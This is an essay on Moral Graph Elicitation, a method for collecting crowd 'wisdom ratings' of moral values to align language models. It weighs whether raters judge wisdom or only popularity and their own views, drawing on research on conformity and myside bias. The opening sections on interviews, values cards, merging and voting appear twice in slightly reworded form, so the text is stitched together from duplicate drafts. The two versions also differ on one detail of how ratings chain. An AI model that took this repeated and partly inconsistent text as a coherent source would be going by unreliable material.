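# Telling wisdom from popularity when crowds rate moral values

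## What a wisdom rating is and how a moral graph collects it

Companies that build language models have to decide how those models should respond when people disagree about what is right. Several research teams have proposed asking a large number of ordinary people what a model should care about, combining the answers, usually by some kind of vote, and training the model on the result. In a newer proposal, people instead judge which of two moral values is wiser in a particular situation. Each judgment is a wisdom rating, and the researchers use these ratings to rank the values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected wisdom ratings from 500 Americans using a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. They assembled the ratings into a moral graph, a network whose nodes are values and whose arrows point to the value that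 raters judged wiser.

In one of the study's situations, a parent asks ChatGPT how to make a ten-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Some participants thought ChatGPT's answer should focus on discipline, and others thought it should focus on curiosity. Raters then read about a person who used to live by "inspiring discipline" and came to live by "igniting curiosity", and most of them agreed that this person had become wiser. The graph therefore has an arrow from discipline to curiosity. Whether their agreement is evidence about how to treat the boy, and not only about the raters, depends on why they said yes. The possible reasons depend on what they read and what the researchers asked them.

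### Interviews and values cards

When people talk about values, they usually mean something like freedom, family or justice. Klingefjord and colleagues consider such words too vague to steer a model or to compare. They build on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treats values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than instrumental reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because intimacy is something the person cherishes, while opening hours are a practical condition.

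*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* gives as its final definition of a value a set of things a person pays attention to that often go together in one kind of choice, each of which the person regards as part of living well. In a talk of the same title, Klingefjord uses honesty as an example. One honest person attends to a bodily sense of whether they can fully endorse what they are saying. Another considers whether a listener might take their words more strongly than they meant them, and a third checks claims against rigorous methods. The method counts these as three different values, even though all of them are called honesty.

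The study collects these lists through an interview. A participant picks one of three scenarios: the parent with the reluctant son, a Christian girl asking for advice as she considers an abortion, or a user who wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th, 2021 carried at the US Capitol. A chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, asks what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply. People tend to begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks about similar choices they have made, the good the rule is meant to protect, an episode in their own life, or someone they admire. Finally, it writes a values card with a title, a one-line summary and the list of things to attend to, and the participant can revise the card. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

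A transcript that the researchers published illustrates the process. The participant opened with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and equated abortion with murder. Under questioning, they recalled a pregnancy scare in college, how frightened they had been, and how little they had considered the consequences. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant liked it, then objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate their own. The chatbot assured them that the card applied only to them, and they settled for "Yes but only with fellow Christians." That reassurance seems hard to reconcile with the project's aim of shaping one model for everybody. The printed card has no such restriction, so later raters see it without knowing about the participant's reservation.

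The interview may also change the values it is meant to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a persistent effect, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a short exchange about a dilemma temporarily shifted priorities towards personal concerns.

Different people often arrive at nearly the same card, so the next step merges duplicates. Software looks for existing cards whose lists lie close to the new one in an embedding space, a numerical representation in which texts of similar meaning sit near each other. A language model then checks the candidates against four conditions:

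- Anyone following one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind both cards would treat any remaining difference as an oversight to fix.

If a card passes, the participant sees the existing version in place of their own and reports how well it fits. If none passes, the new card joins the pool. Asked afterwards, 95% felt that their merged card represented them well. Merging also determines how popular each value appears, since the number of people who "hold" a value is the number whose interviews the model merged into one card. A looser prompt would make some values look more common even if participants' views stayed the same.

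### Why the researchers do not want a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues object to choosing the best cards by vote, for two reasons. First, much apparent disagreement about values comes from differences in people's circumstances, such as whether they live in a city or a small town, alone or in a family of twelve. A vote or an average discards the knowledge of which value works where. Second, people learn over time, and someone who has been through a hard situation may have noticed what most others have not. A vote favours those others, so it selects what the researchers call "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

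The researchers compare the process to recruiting for an unusual job. Asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals would work better than having everyone in the world vote on the candidates. Wisdom ratings can form such a chain. If one rater puts A above B and another puts D above A, a ranking algorithm can pass B's support on to A and then to D. This assumes that "wiser than" carries over from step to step, which the researchers acknowledge needs more study.

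The paper offers one piece of evidence that the chain surfaces expertise. A language model found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about thirteen. As more ratings came in, it rose to the top of the ranking, while its position in a plain vote count slipped slightly. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but it is only one value in one scenario, and having faced a decision is a loose proxy for having become wise about it.

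The case against voting is a good argument against counting how many people hold each value, but the method still relies on majorities. An arrow enters the graph because enough raters approved of a step from one value to another. The raters are therefore still voting, but on steps instead of values, and the method may share the familiar faults of polls.

### What "wiser" means

When raters approve a step from value A to value B, they are judging B wiser than A in some context. By the paper's definition, a person considers B wiser if, once they have learned to choose by B, they no longer need to choose by A in that context. The paper gives two reasons why A might become unnecessary. B may clarify what was important about A all along, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or B may balance A against other things that matter, as when someone learns when honesty should come before tact. The philosopher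 Ruth Chang calls this a more comprehensive value. The definition requires only that each step make sense to someone who takes it, and doesn't appeal to an ultimate standard of morality.

Many changes in outlook do not count as gains in wisdom. The parenting scenario also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment, and participants rated neither it nor igniting curiosity as better than the other. A parent who turned from curiosity to family life would have decided that something else mattered, which the researchers call a shift in focus. They see a move from discipline to curiosity differently, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it.

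This standard is demanding, because a rater who meant "wiser" in the paper's sense would have to believe that a parent who has learned to spot a child's interests can stop attending to discipline altogether whenever motivation is the problem. I suspect few parents believe that. A rater who thinks only that curiosity deserves more weight than the person in the story used to give it could still say that the person had become wiser.

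## What a wisdom rating is and how a moral graph collects it

Companies that build language models have to decide how those models should respond when people disagree about what is right. Several research teams have proposed involving the public by asking many ordinary people what a model should care about, combining their answers, usually by some kind of vote, and training the model on the result. A newer proposal replaces the vote with a ranking built from wisdom ratings. A wisdom rating is one person's judgment about which of two moral values is wiser in a particular situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected wisdom ratings from 500 Americans and assembled them into a moral graph, a network whose nodes are values and whose arrows point to the value that raters judged wiser. They call the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation.

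In one situation from the study, a parent has a ten-year-old son who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The parent asks ChatGPT how to make him behave. Some participants thought ChatGPT's answer should focus on discipline, and others thought it should focus on curiosity. Raters then read about a person who used to live by "inspiring discipline" and came to live by "igniting curiosity" instead. Most of them agreed that this person had become wiser, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity. The arrow shows what most raters thought, but whether it is also evidence about how to treat the boy depends on why they agreed. To see the possible reasons, we need to know what the raters read and what the researchers asked them.

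### Interviews and values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues consider the words people usually use for values, such as freedom, family or justice, too vague to steer a model or to compare. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in making choices and that matter to them for more than instrumental reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes, whereas opening hours are a practical condition.

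To make this usable, the researchers ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. In their final definition, a value is a set of things a person pays attention to that often go together in one kind of choice, each of which the person regards as part of living well. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord uses honesty as an example. One honest person attends to a bodily sense of whether they can fully endorse what they are saying. Another watches for signs that a listener might take their words more strongly than they meant them, and a third checks claims against rigorous methods. The method counts these as three different values, although all of them are called honesty.

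The study collects these lists through an interview. A participant picks one of three scenarios: the parent with the reluctant son, a Christian girl asking for advice about whether to have an abortion, or a user asking what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, asks what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply. People tend to begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks about similar choices they have made, the good the rule is meant to protect, an episode in their own life, or someone they admire. Finally, it writes a values card with a title, a one-line summary and the list of things to attend to, and the participant can revise the card. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

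In one transcript from the paper, a participant opened with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and equated abortion with murder. Over the next few questions they recalled a pregnancy scare in college, how frightened they had been, and how little they had thought through the consequences. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant liked it, then objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate their own. The chatbot assured them that the card was specific to them, which seems inconsistent with the project's aim of shaping one model for everybody. The participant settled for "Yes but only with fellow Christians", but the printed card has no such restriction, and later raters who see it don't know about the reservation.

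The interview may also change the values it is meant to record. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a lasting effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a temporary shift in priorities towards personal concerns after a short exchange about a dilemma.

Different people often arrive at nearly the same card, so the next step merges duplicates. Software looks for existing cards whose lists lie close to the new one in an embedding space, a numerical representation in which texts of similar meaning sit near each other. A language model then checks the candidates against four conditions:

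- Anyone following one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind both cards would treat any remaining difference as an oversight to fix.

If a card passes, the participant sees the existing version in place of their own and reports how well it fits. If none passes, the new card joins the pool. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that their merged card represented them well. Merging also determines how popular each value appears, because the number of people who "hold" a value is the number whose interviews the model merged into one card. A looser prompt would make some values look more common even if no one's views had changed.

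### Why the researchers do not want a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the best cards by vote. First, people live in different circumstances (in a city or a small town, alone or in a family of twelve), and much apparent disagreement about values comes from this. A vote or an average loses the knowledge of which value works where. Second, people learn over time, and someone who has been through a hard situation may have noticed what most others have not. A vote would favour the majority and so choose what the researchers call "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

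The researchers compare this to recruiting for an unusual job. Asking everyone in the world to vote on the candidates would work badly. It would be better to ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the chain of referrals. Wisdom ratings can form a similar chain. If one rater puts A above B and another puts D above A, a ranking algorithm can pass A's support on to D. This assumes that D is also wiser than B, which the researchers acknowledge needs more study.

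There is one piece of evidence that the chain brings up expertise. A language model found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22%, or about 13 interviews. As more ratings came in, that value rose to the top of the ranking, while its position in a plain vote count slipped slightly. This pattern would be expected if the argument is right, but it covers only one value in one scenario, and having faced a decision is only a rough sign of having become wise about it.

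The case against voting is a good argument against counting how many people hold each value, but the method still relies on majorities. An arrow enters the graph because enough raters approved of a step from one value to another. People are therefore still voting, but on steps instead of values, and the method may share the familiar faults of polls.

### What "wiser" means

Raters who approve a step from value A to value B are judging that B is wiser. In the paper's definition, a person considers B wiser than A in some context if, once they have learned to choose by B, they no longer need to choose by A there. The paper gives two reasons why A might become unnecessary. B may clarify what was important about A all along, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or B may balance A against other things that matter, as when someone learns when honesty should come before tact. The philosopher Ruth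 Chang calls this a more comprehensive value. The definition requires only that each step make sense to someone who takes it, and doesn't appeal to an ultimate standard of morality.

Many changes in outlook do not count as gains in wisdom. The parenting scenario also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment, and participants did not rate either this value or igniting curiosity as wiser than the other. A parent who moved from curiosity to family life would have decided that something else was important, which the researchers call a shift in focus. Moving from discipline to curiosity is different, in their view, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it.

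This is a demanding standard. A rater who meant "wiser" in the paper's sense would have to believe that a parent who has learned to spot a child's interests can stop attending to discipline altogether whenever motivation is the problem. Probably few parents believe that. A rater could say the person in the story had become wiser while believing only that curiosity deserves more weight than the person used to give it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their stories make the intended reading more likely but don't guarantee it.

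The definition also concerns someone who has learned to live by B, whereas the raters judge a stranger's progress from a written account. The researchers believe people can do this, citing how strongly participants converged on the direction of the arrows. Good judgment would produce that convergence, but so would a shared preference or a habit of agreeing.

### The story and the question

The intended sense of "wiser" is hard to apply to two cards alone, so each comparison comes with a transition story, a short first-person account of a fictional character who moves from one value to the other. GPT-4 first groups values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. Before writing the story for a given pair, it works out what both values were really about, what became clear about the earlier one, and how each item on the earlier card changes in light of the later one.

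For discipline and curiosity, in the context "When motivation is an issue", the model identified personal growth and achievement as the shared aim. In the finished story, the narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models, and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual talk with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy, unforced research, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

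The story doesn't mention a child or homework. The narrator describes their own enthusiasm for a hobby, whereas the parent's problem was a boy with no enthusiasm for the task in front of him. The narrator's eyes light up, which is nearly the wording of the first item on the curiosity card. The model was instructed to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the story was almost bound to show one. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation, since nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway raters, and they hope to use real transitions from people's own conversations in future. They also see a merit in the stories, because raters meet a reason before voting, as members of a citizens' assembly do. In the closing survey, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, though any rater who learned this from a story was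 also changed by it.

Each participant reads three stories, along with the cards, and answers whether the person in each one became wiser. The software picks stories with themes close to the value the participant described in the interview some minutes earlier, so raters mostly judge values similar to their own.

### From ratings to arrows

The team has published two different accounts of how these answers become arrows. In the 2024 paper, a rater can answer yes, no or not sure, and the graph gains an arrow when a majority agrees that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 write-up of the same study, describes a stricter procedure. (The institute is the research group behind the method, OpenAI funded the work, and DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the project's name at the time.) Raters can call the change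 an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move between unrelated or parallel concerns, or say they are unsure. The team discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should run the other way. It also discards pairs whose answers have high entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the options.

If $p_i$ is the share of raters who choose option $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when four options draw equal support. If 60% of raters see an increase in wisdom, 20% see a decrease, and 10% choose each of the remaining options, the entropy is about 1.57. If 90% see an increase and the rest split evenly between "unrelated" and "unsure", it is about 0.57. A bare majority rule treats these pairs alike. A limit on entropy, together with the check on direction, could admit the near-unanimous pair and exclude the divided one. The institute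 refers readers to its code for the details.

The number of options matters as much as the rule. With only three, a rater who thinks the narrator went backwards and a rater who thinks discipline and curiosity meet different needs both have to say no. A fourth option lets the researchers tell them apart. In the 2023 account, the team had 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider and dropped 2 because raters disagreed about the direction. The paper reports 100 arrows, so the two write-ups presumably also differ in how many votes a pair needed.

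The researchers recruited 500 people through the online platform Prolific to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values after merging and only one small cycle, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But 500 people with three stories each make at most 1,500 ratings, an average of fifteen or fewer for each of the 100 arrows. Eight out of fifteen is a majority, and a fair coin tossed fifteen times has a 50% chance of landing heads at least eight times. If the graph really rests on a bare majority rule, some arrows could reflect little more than chance, and the stricter rule would protect better against that.

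### Later runs

The 500-person study was supposed to be a pilot. In 2023 the institute planned a graph with 100 cases instead of three and participants from all over the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. By the time of the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues were fine-tuning a model on what they described as a new, larger graph.

The work that followed relied on synthetic data. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to generate training data according to the same theories of moral learning and to have crowd workers evaluate the finished model. The proposal also raises the worry that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as under way and a proposed graph on San Francisco housing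 policy as still needing funding. The institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a small open model trained on synthetic conversations, with a chain of prompts used to identify what deserved attention in each one. The model's published training procedure has no step in which people rate transitions.

No new round of human ratings seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on how people rate transitions in a moral graph still comes from one American sample reading stories written by a 2023 model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's posts up to February 2026 cover market design, institutions and the character of AI models, and none has a title that mentions new ratings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents Moral Graph Elicitation again as a case study, with the 2024 paper as evidence. It describes the wider family of approaches as still mostly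 theoretical, with few implementations, and leaves open whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations.

### Four rival explanations

Raters could have favoured igniting curiosity for at least four reasons unrelated to its being wiser. First, curiosity may be the more common value. Ratings would then follow popularity, whereas judgments of wisdom would sometimes put a value that few people hold above one that many do. Second, raters may already hold the value themselves and approve of anyone who adopts it. Their ratings would then differ from those of people who hold discipline or neither value. Third, raters may tend to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Such raters would also say yes to a story that runs from curiosity to discipline, but someone judging wisdom could not consistently approve both. Fourth, raters may have responded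 to a well-told story. Fewer of them would then approve of the same change in a flat retelling, even though the two values were the same.

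## Whether people call a value wise because it is common

Raters may have approved of the move from discipline to curiosity because they thought most parents now believe in curiosity. Psychologists call the mental shortcut from "most people do this" to "this is right" the common-is-moral heuristic. There is good evidence that people connect being common with being right. There is much less evidence that learning how common something is changes a person's own moral opinion, the effect that would distort a wisdom rating.

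### Surveys

*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses data from the European Values Study, in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to find it more justified. Each person also tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were frequent than about the others. The proposed explanation for the stronger association among less religious people is that they seldom take their moral judgments from religious authorities, and so rely more on what others do.

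The link looks even stronger in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 behaviours in ten situations, such as laughing out loud in a library or kissing in a job interview. Across the 150 combinations, average ratings of commonness and appropriateness correlated at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.88). Averaging over many people removes their individual disagreements, so the link within one person's judgments is probably weaker. Appropriateness is also broader than morality. People who object to reading a newspaper at the movies mostly think it makes no sense, and few would call it wrong.

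Neither survey shows that commonness causes approval. Approval could also make a behaviour common, since people tend to avoid what they disapprove of, and Eriksson and colleagues accept that each may influence the other. Someone who cheats on their taxes also has a motive to believe both that everybody does it and that it is justified. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change how common a behaviour appears and see whether moral judgments change too.

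### Experiments that vary how common a behaviour is

*Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) reports that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral" in an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people pair two concepts. In later experiments, participants inferred what people ought to do from what people commonly do, and the reverse, and confused the two when recalling what they had read. Information about what was common affected their moral judgments even when it concerned another country, where they faced no pressure to fit in.

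Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested in nine experiments whether people judge behavior as more moral when it is common. Participants gave moral ratings after each round of a public goods game, in which players either give up money to benefit the group or keep it (Karolinska Institutet, 2017). They judged both altruistic and selfish choices as more moral when those choices were common, but still rated altruism above selfishness overall. An arrow in a moral graph records only which of two values raters judged wiser, so a similar effect on wisdom ratings would mostly change arrows between values that raters already considered close.

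In later experiments, *Inequality Aversion and the Common-is-Moral Heuristic shape Third-party Morality* varied how common a choice was separately from how much inequality it produced. Both affected moral judgments, so a dislike of unequal outcomes does not fully explain the influence of commonness.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, reports less clear results from six studies with 2,671 participants. In five of them, participants read short scenarios about behaviours such as cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals, and rated each behaviour on 100-point scales. After ten trivia questions, they read that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario were doing it, then rated the same behaviours again. The pooled results below cover the behaviours that people tend to view negatively. They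 are given in *d*, which measures the size of a change in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| What participants rated | Change when told 80% | Change when told 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |
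| How moral they personally think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |

Participants changed their beliefs about what other people think but hardly changed their own moral opinions. The average effect on their own opinions was near zero, but it varied with the kind of behaviour. For fairness and for conventions such as keeping quiet in a library, participants' own moral ratings rose when the behaviour was common and fell when it was uncommon, while for harmful acts and matters of taste they fell in both cases. In the five separate studies, the change in participants' own moral ratings differed between the 80% and 20% groups by 1.4 to 6.2 points, and the change in their beliefs about others' moral views differed by 15.5 to 21 points.

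The results may differ from Lindstrom's because participants were judging different things. Deutchman's participants judged familiar acts and had given an opinion on each a few minutes earlier, so they had a reason to stay consistent. Lindstrom's judged players in an abstract game, about which few people have settled views. Someone reading a transition story is somewhere in between, because they know what discipline and curiosity are but have probably never compared these two cards. They might also take the question "did this person become wiser?" to mean "would most people say so?" If so, their answers could shift as much as beliefs about others did.

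### Conformity

Other experiments give participants a group to agree or disagree with. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 103 Polish students to read 20 short descriptions of mildly objectionable behaviour and say whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. The students first answered at home, then again about two weeks later in a laboratory. There they answered after three people working for the researchers, who always gave the opposite of the student's original answer. The students switched 43% of the time. The rate varied widely between descriptions, with 64 of 102 students switching on one and 7 of 103 on another.

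In a second study, 138 British students did the same in virtual reality, surrounded by avatars. They switched 30% of the time when they believed people controlled the avatars and 26% when they believed an AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies, participants kept most of their answers even when everyone else in the group disagreed.

Some of these switches would have happened without any pressure, because the researchers chose ambiguous cases. They had no control group answering twice alone to show how many, but they point to earlier work in which moral judgments made about a week apart correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. If answers split evenly between "good" and "bad", a correlation in that range means 15% to 20% of them change. The 43% is well above this, while the figures for avatars are only somewhat above it.

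Conformity also depends on what people are judging. The Polish students changed their judgments less often about people who hurt others (32%) than about people who acted unfairly (52%). In earlier research that Bocian and colleagues review, participants conformed less on moral norms than on social norms and decency. In another study, participants followed a majority that judged actions by moral rules, but not one that judged actions by their consequences.

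Participants in a moral graph study rate stories alone, so they have nobody to please, but they could still treat other people's views as information. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* (Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to this situation. Participants chose between saving (or losing) ten pandas for certain and a 50% chance of saving (or losing) some other number. They then guessed a group's choices and learned after each guess whether they were right. The feedback was set to make the group look either cautious or fond of risk. When participants chose again for themselves, their choices moved towards the group's. The shift persisted three days later among the 138 people who completed both sessions and passed the checks, which suggests they were not just briefly trying to fit in.

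### From behaviours to values

None of these experiments asked which of two values is wiser. Most concern visible acts and whether they are moral, permissible or appropriate, and Jiang's concerns willingness to take risks. What a person attends to when choosing is harder to observe and count than an act. Asking which value is "wiser" could also reverse the effect, because people often think of wisdom as unusual. A rater who hears that nearly everyone already lives by a value might therefore find it less wise. The experiments make it plausible that popularity affects wisdom ratings, but they don't establish the size or direction of the effect.

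Popularity could affect a moral graph even if raters never see a vote count, because they can guess from experience which values are common. For example, a parent who has read a few articles about child-rearing may well have a sense of whether curiosity or discipline is in fashion.

The software's choice of stories can also favour common values. Because Klingefjord and colleagues matched stories to each participant's own value, a value with many similar cards in the pool also has many likely raters. Suppose 100 of the 500 participants hold values close to curiosity and ten hold values close to some rarer concern. If each group has ten stories available and each participant rates three, the stories about curiosity would average 30 ratings each and the others three. If the researchers required at least five ratings for an arrow, they would probably lose most of the arrows around the rarer concern,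 however wise it was. The matching gives common values more chances to be rated, but it does not make anyone rate them more highly.

A separate step in the study used past votes directly. To check whether values from one scenario applied to others, the researchers asked participants which of several cards would be wise to use in the scenario they had picked. The software took the 12 cards with the most votes per viewing and the 12 newest, then showed the six closest to the participant's own value. Dividing votes by viewings is fairer than counting votes, because a card cannot win just by appearing often, but early luck can decide which cards people continue to see. Participants chose cards about 38% of the time, so a card with exactly that appeal has a 24% chance ($0.62^3$) of receiving no votes from three people. Once it is no longer among the newest, it might never be shown again. These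 choices did not create arrows, but a larger project that selected its transition stories this way could exclude values because of a few early votes.

### Telling raters how common a value is

An experiment could directly measure how perceived popularity affects wisdom ratings. Every rater would read the same story and the same two cards. A random third would also read that 15% of people hold the value the character ends up with, another third would read that 85% do, and the rest would get no figure. If 55% of raters call the character wiser when they believe the value is common, but only 45% do when they believe it is rare, then under a majority rule the arrow exists only when raters believe the value is common.

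Deutchman's results suggest two additions. Raters should also say separately whether other people would call the character wiser, so that the researchers can tell a change in raters' own opinions from a change in what they believe others think. And a random half of the raters should guess how common the value is before they see any figure. In Deutchman's studies, people who already thought a behaviour was common raised their estimate of others' approval less when they read that it was common. A rater who already assumes that 85% of parents favour curiosity learns nothing from reading that figure, so a null result could mean either that popularity has no influence or that it had already influenced raters before the study.

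The wording of the figure matters too. In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz asked people what a fictional character would infer from how common a behaviour was. Participants expected the character to see behaviours common in the character's own group as particularly moral, but commonness in another group made no difference. "85% of parents in your state" might therefore have a larger effect than "85% of people". Naming a specific group would also help researchers avoid inventing numbers, because they could look for real groups in which the value is common or rare. They would then have to vary the type of group separately, or they could mistake loyalty to a group for deference to a majority.

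Such an experiment needs more raters than a moral graph usually has for one arrow. Detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 70% takes about 350 raters in each group, given the conventional 80% chance of finding it and a 5% significance level. A realistic version would randomise the figures across many transitions and estimate the average effect. It would also repeat some transitions often enough to show whether popularity raises the ratings of some values and lowers those of others.

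### When commonness is fair evidence

If popularity does raise wisdom ratings, a defender of the method could argue that it should. If most parents have come to favour curiosity, a rater with no children would be foolish to ignore that. This argument is reasonable when people have reached their views independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities tend to be reliable under these conditions.

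Suppose fifteen people each consider which of two values is wiser, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Ten choose B and five choose A. If the two values seemed equally likely to be wiser beforehand, the odds in favour of B are now

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10-5} \approx 7.6 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now suppose that nine of the ten people who chose B copied the tenth. Only six independent judgments remain, one for B and five for A, and the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of A. The vote count is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one we are in.

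People copy many of their values from parents, schools and churches. The interviews behind a moral graph could help here, because they ask about participants' own experiences. When several women who had considered an abortion each arrived at "Informed Autonomy" while describing what happened to them, their agreement is better evidence than if the same number of people had repeated a slogan. Their answers are still not fully independent, because the women live in the same country and may have absorbed the same ideas.

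Raters should not treat a value's popularity as a reason to approve of it, even when the people who hold it reached it independently. The researchers already know from the interviews how many participants hold each value. If fifteen raters approve of a step from one value to another because they believe most people favour the second, their ratings add no new information, and the graph counts one fact about popularity as fifteen judgments of wisdom. Anyone who thinks popularity is good evidence could add it to the ranking once, as a separate number with an explicit weight, and ask raters to judge the step itself.

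## Endorsing a change away from one's own value

Suppose a parent tells the interviewer that discipline matters most, then reads about someone who moved from discipline to curiosity. If the parent calls the change a step backwards, they may only be defending their own view, but that can't explain why they would say the person became wiser. For much the same reason, courts give more credit to statements that damage the speaker's own interests. Approval from a parent who already lives by curiosity is weaker evidence, because that parent would probably have approved whether or not curiosity is wiser. How much weaker depends on how strongly people favour the values they already hold.

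### How strongly people favour their own views

People think very well of their own morals. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked participants how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. On a seven-point scale, participants gave themselves 6.10 for being trustworthy and the average person 4.30. Part of such a gap is reasonable, since we know less about strangers and a cautious judge gives them middling scores. To estimate this part, the researchers measured how similar participants' self-ratings were and calculated how highly each person could have rated themselves if they had drawn sensible conclusions about others from what they knew of themselves.

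Caution explained very little of the gap for moral traits. Among the 270 people in the main analysis, the whole gap had a *d* of 1.34, and the part that caution could not justify had a *d* of 1.11. About 90% of participants inflated their moral traits in this unjustified way, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for traits such as warmth. But people can think well of their character without thinking their values wise. A parent could feel more honest than most people and still have doubts about discipline. Earlier research that Tappin and McKay review found that people exaggerate their wisdom less than their morality, so people may flatter themselves less when asked who became "wiser" than when asked who became more moral.

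Research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they suit one's own side, is more relevant. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the quality of invented studies on whether it deters murder. The methods were the same and only the results differed, yet both groups rated the studies higher when the results agreed with their views. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 broadly similar experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245 (a *d* of about 0.5), and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

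Some of this may be sensible. As Ditto and colleagues point out, someone with good grounds for a belief has reason to be suspicious of evidence against it, and experiments can rarely rule this out completely. A parent who has seen discipline work for three children has reason to doubt a story in which it fails. Their refusal to endorse curiosity could come from bias or from knowledge, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

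Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing other topics or other raters. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports that people preferred to share news stories that suited their politics, and more strongly so on highly moralized issues, whether the stories were true or fake. Recruiting open-minded raters may not help either. Most cognitive biases are weaker in people who score high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for reasons against one's own view, but myside bias is an exception, according to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. In one study it reviews, participants gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those who scored as open-minded did so about as much as the rest.

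In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, the study most like a wisdom rating, 803 Americans read about someone very different from themselves whose outlook changed, for example from atheist to religious or from sexist to egalitarian. They rated, on a scale up to 9, how much the change brought out something that had always been deep within that person. For changes in a conservative direction, conservatives gave an average of 6.63 and liberals 4.89. For changes in a liberal direction, liberals gave an average of 6.11 and conservatives 5.57.

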